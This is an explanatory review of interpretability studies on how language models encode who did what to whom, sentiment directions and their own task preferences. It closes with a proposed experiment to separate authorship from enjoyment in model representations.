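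Zhou also tested facts in which both entities are people, such as "Alice loves Bob. Carol loves David." A question about such a fact can ask for either of two argument slots, the person loved ("Whom does Alice love?") or the person who loves ("Who loves Bob?"). Changing the slot moved the state in a consistent direction. Adding the average change to the states for questions about new people gave the intended answer 52% of the time in Qwen, 65% in Gemma and 34% in Llama, while adding random vectors did so at most 1.7% of the time. The fact's position and the slot together explained 65 to 82% of the variation in state between questions, and the identity of the person in the question explained none.

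So the models represent which side of the relation a question is about, which a bare link between Alice and Bob would not allow. But the direction for the slot was similar across all five relations tested (loving, trusting, helping, visiting and paying), so it seems to represent something like "the person named after the verb" rather than "the person loved". It may also partly reflect the wording of the questions, because "whom does" was always used for one slot and "who" for the other.

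### A grid of people and relations

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, looked at the answers' own tokens in the story instead of the end of the question. They generated short stories about three entities with up to four relations each. One of their examples contains these facts:

| | 1. Created | 2. Bought | 3. Sold | 4. Favourite object |
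|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nick | lamp | brush | mat | table |
| 2. Jay | stamp | jar | shirt | belt |
| 3. Gary | ball | book | phone | fork |

Each object has two numbers, one for the entity and one for the relation, assigned in the order the story introduces them, so "fork" is (3, 4). The researchers took the hidden states at the objects' tokens in layer 15 of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, and looked for the few directions that best predict both numbers. Two to five directions were enough to predict them nearly perfectly. When the researchers plotted the states along two of these directions, the objects formed a rough grid like the table.

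The models also use the grid to answer questions. The researchers asked questions such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", where Perm is the city Sean lives in, so the model had to infer the relation from the example and apply it to Jose. When the researchers moved the state of the example's answer one column along the grid, the model became less likely to give the original answer and more likely to give the answer for the next relation. Disturbing states within the grid also lowered accuracy sharply, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect.

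The grid can also separate the facts given in a prompt from what a model would otherwise predict. In one test, a prompt gave a nurse and a chief executive different home countries, then gave the sex of the person living in each country. A readout of the grid at the word "female" identified the right person 95% of the time when the facts matched the stereotype and 94% of the time when they contradicted it, so the strong association between chief executives and men evidently didn't disrupt the readout.

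The column numbers depend on something about the relation, not just a count of the objects mentioned for each person. Dai and colleagues tested this by keeping the first person's facts in their usual order and shuffling those of the other two. The directions they had found in the unshuffled stories still predicted the columns well, with an $R^2$ of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect. In the example, this would mean that Gary's fork still falls roughly in the fourth column even if the story mentions it before the ball. The model must therefore match Gary's favourite object with Nick's and Jay's. Comparing the exact verbs would not always be enough to do this, because the stories vary their wording.

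The researchers tested meaning more directly with stories in which some of a person's relations were similar, such as the pair "works as" and "serves as" and the pair "hates being" and "dislikes being". Within the grid, the states for jobs the person held were similar to each other and different from the states for jobs the person disliked. Because this result contrasts what someone does with what they like, it is the closest published result to a comparison of authorship with enjoyment.

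The order of the relations might explain the groups in the grid, because similar relations always stood next to each other and neighbouring places in the grid should have similar states anyway. The researchers partly dealt with this by moving the boundary between similar relations, so that in some stories the first relation differed from the other three and in others the last one did. The groups in the grid moved with the boundary, which order alone can't explain. But in the stories about jobs, the two groups also differed in sentiment, and a word such as "but" or "yet" usually marked the boundary. The model might have separated neutral statements from unhappy ones without representing the difference between having a job and disliking it.

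The two accounts don't contradict each other, because they concern different tokens and Zhou's main method removes any meaning that two questions share. Together, they are good evidence that models locate facts in a prompt mainly by order. A model also has to use the verb at some stage to answer both "What does Alice eat?" and "What does Alice carry?" It could match the verb in the question to the same verb in the list without representing what the verb means. The shuffled stories suggest that models do more than match words, but neither study shows that a fact's stored state distinguishes making something from liking it.

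### Enjoyment as a pairing plus positive feeling

Enjoyment might not need a representation of its own. A model could store a pairing of Anna with *Frankenstein* and add a positive feeling. If $\mathbf{b}$ is a vector for the pairing and $\mathbf{g}$ is a direction that runs from negative to positive, the fact would be

$$\mathbf{s} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{Anna, Frankenstein}} + \lambda\,\mathbf{g}$$

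The number $\lambda$ would be large for "loved", smaller for "liked" and negative for "hated". It would therefore represent the degree of enjoyment, which has no counterpart in authorship.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found a direction that represents sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They used five methods on short film reviews with positive or negative adjectives, and the methods gave similar results. The direction also responds to negation. In 27 examples where the sentence negated a word such as "fail" or "doubt", as in "You never fail", the word started out negative along it and in most cases became positive by layer 10.

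To test whether the model uses the direction, they removed it from every token in a set of real film reviews that the model had classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Since guessing would give 50%, the model lost 38 of its 50 percentage points above chance, or 76%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%.

To track who enjoyed what, a model needs a separate sentiment for each person, rather than one for the whole text as in a film review. Tigges and colleagues tested this with stories about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them. Both are invited to a gala, and the story ends with "John feels very". The researchers compared how strongly Pythia 2.8B favoured "excited" and "nervous" as the next word. The model could favour the word that matched John's attitude to parties, so it didn't simply add up all the sentiment in the story.

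Before the model used the information about John's feelings, attention heads moved much of it from the word "hates" to the comma after "John hates parties" and to the later mention of John's name. When the researchers replaced only the information that attention reads from the commas, using a story with the opposite feelings, the model's preference for the right word shrank by 37%. Doing the same for the words before the commas shrank it by 38%. When 22 tokens of irrelevant text followed each statement, the full stops ending the statements mattered 15% more than the words before them. A researcher looking for information about Anna's enjoyment only at the word "enjoyed" could therefore miss much of it.

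These results make the simple formula plausible but leave three problems. First, the formula doesn't specify what the feeling is about. John could be excited because he loves parties or because the story portrays him as cheerful, and the test didn't include anything else he likes or dislikes. In "Anna enjoyed *Frankenstein* but hated *Dracula*", the model must attach opposite values to two books for the same reader.

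The formula also can't distinguish enjoying a book from other positive connections with it. Anna might praise *Frankenstein* in a review without having enjoyed it, or win a copy in a raffle. Nor can it distinguish authorship from other neutral relations. "Wrote" is neutral, so $\lambda$ would be about zero, leaving only the pairing, which fits someone who owned, edited or translated the book equally well. If the formula were right, an association with a sign and a strength would be enough to represent enjoyment, but not authorship.

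Finally, Tigges and colleagues suspect that their direction for positive feeling combines several more specific ones. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises two later findings that support different conclusions. Sofroniew and colleagues identified 171 directions for separate emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that a model could represent enjoyment more specifically than as something positive. But Lu, Song and Wang found one axis in Qwen2.5 14B that influences judgments of value, sentiment and truth. Along an axis like that, a book Anna enjoyed might look much like a statement the model treats as true.

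### The model's own preferences

Gilg and colleagues mainly study what a model itself prefers, rather than what it records about Anna. They gave Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5 122B pairs of tasks, such as a maths problem and a story to write, and let each model choose which to complete. They used these choices to calculate a score for each task, then trained a linear probe to predict the score from the model's hidden state. They call the probe's weights the preference vector. On new tasks, the correlation between the predicted and actual scores was 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

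In Gemma, the vector also controls which task the model chooses. When the researchers added it to the first task's tokens and subtracted it from the second's, Gemma chose the first task about 99% of the time. With the signs reversed, it did so about 1% of the time. An earlier report from the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, had found a shift of only about 17 percentage points. Much of the difference may be due to the layers used. The earlier report used a direction from layer 31, whereas the later experiment changed the states at layer 23, where the effect was strongest. The researchers couldn't produce a similar effect in Qwen.

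The preferences belong to whatever character the model is playing. After an instruction such as "you adore cheese", the vector's scores for tasks about cheese rose along with the model's tendency to choose them. When Gemma was in its normal role, the scores were lower for harmful tasks than for harmless ones. The order reversed when a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, but the scores predicted that character's choices only weakly, with a correlation of 0.24.

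Gilg and colleagues distinguish evaluative representations, such as ice cream being good, from descriptive ones, such as ice cream being cold. "Anna likes ice cream" is descriptive, because a model can report this fact about Anna without becoming more likely to choose a task about ice cream. The experiments changed the model's role but didn't add information about a third person, so they don't show whether the model's preferences and a third person's share a representation.

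One could test this by comparing "You adore cheese" with "Anna adores cheese". If only the first sentence moved the preference vector, but the model could still answer questions about Anna's tastes after the second, the model would have to store her preference somewhere else. If both sentences moved the vector equally, it might respond to any favourable mention of cheese. The vector responds to more than tasks, because it also separates true statements from false ones.

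### An experiment that changes only the verb

None of these studies directly compares authorship with enjoyment inside a model. Dai and colleagues' stories include both "created" and "favourite object", but in the standard version "created" comes first and "favourite object" last, so a difference between them could be due to their order alone.

A direct test would keep the names and titles the same and change only the verb. Suppose a prompt contains these facts about two invented novels:

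| Novel | Wrote it | Enjoyed it |
|---|---|---|
| *The Copper Orchard* | Anna | Ben |
| *The Ninth Ferry* | Ben | Anna |

This test repeats the one with the Shelleys' two books, except that the prompt states the facts. The four facts should appear in every possible order, so that neither the verb nor the person is tied to a particular position in the list.

This version doesn't control for sentiment, because "enjoyed" is positive and "wrote" is neutral. A larger one could give each novel two co-authors and two readers who feel differently about it:

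| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Anna was glad to have written it | Ben regretted writing it |
| Reader | Cara enjoyed reading it | Dan disliked reading it |

In the second novel, the authors and readers would exchange places. Because there are four people for each book, a disturbance that only made the model give a wrong name would produce the intended name only about a third of the time.

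Let $\mathbf{h}$ be the average state at the end of a question, with A for questions about authors, R for questions about readers, and a plus or minus sign for the feeling. The direction from reader to author is then

$$\mathbf{d} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mathbf{h}_{A+} - \mathbf{h}_{R+}) + (\mathbf{h}_{A-} - \mathbf{h}_{R-})\big]$$

If sentiment adds the same vector for authors and readers, it cancels within each bracket. The order of the facts also cancels, because the averages cover every arrangement. What remains should come from the difference between writing and reading, or from the particular words that express it.

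Researchers could separate meaning from wording by calculating $\mathbf{d}$ with some verbs and testing it with others. Adding it to "Who liked *The Copper Orchard*?" should make the model name the happy author, even if the facts use "penned" and "liked" and the calculation used neither. A random vector of the same length should not have this effect, nor should a vector for an unrelated change, such as from reader to owner. If $\mathbf{d}$ worked only with the original verbs, the model would probably be matching words. If it had no effect with any verbs but the ordinal vector still worked, order would be the better explanation.

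The same comparison should also cover facts learned in training. Mary Shelley's authorship is usually stored in the model's weights, while Anna's enjoyment is stated in the prompt, so any difference between the two could come from where the fact is stored and not from the relation. Researchers could avoid this problem by fine-tuning a model on texts about invented authors and readers, with equal numbers of each and equally varied wording, and then repeating the test without any of the facts in the prompt.
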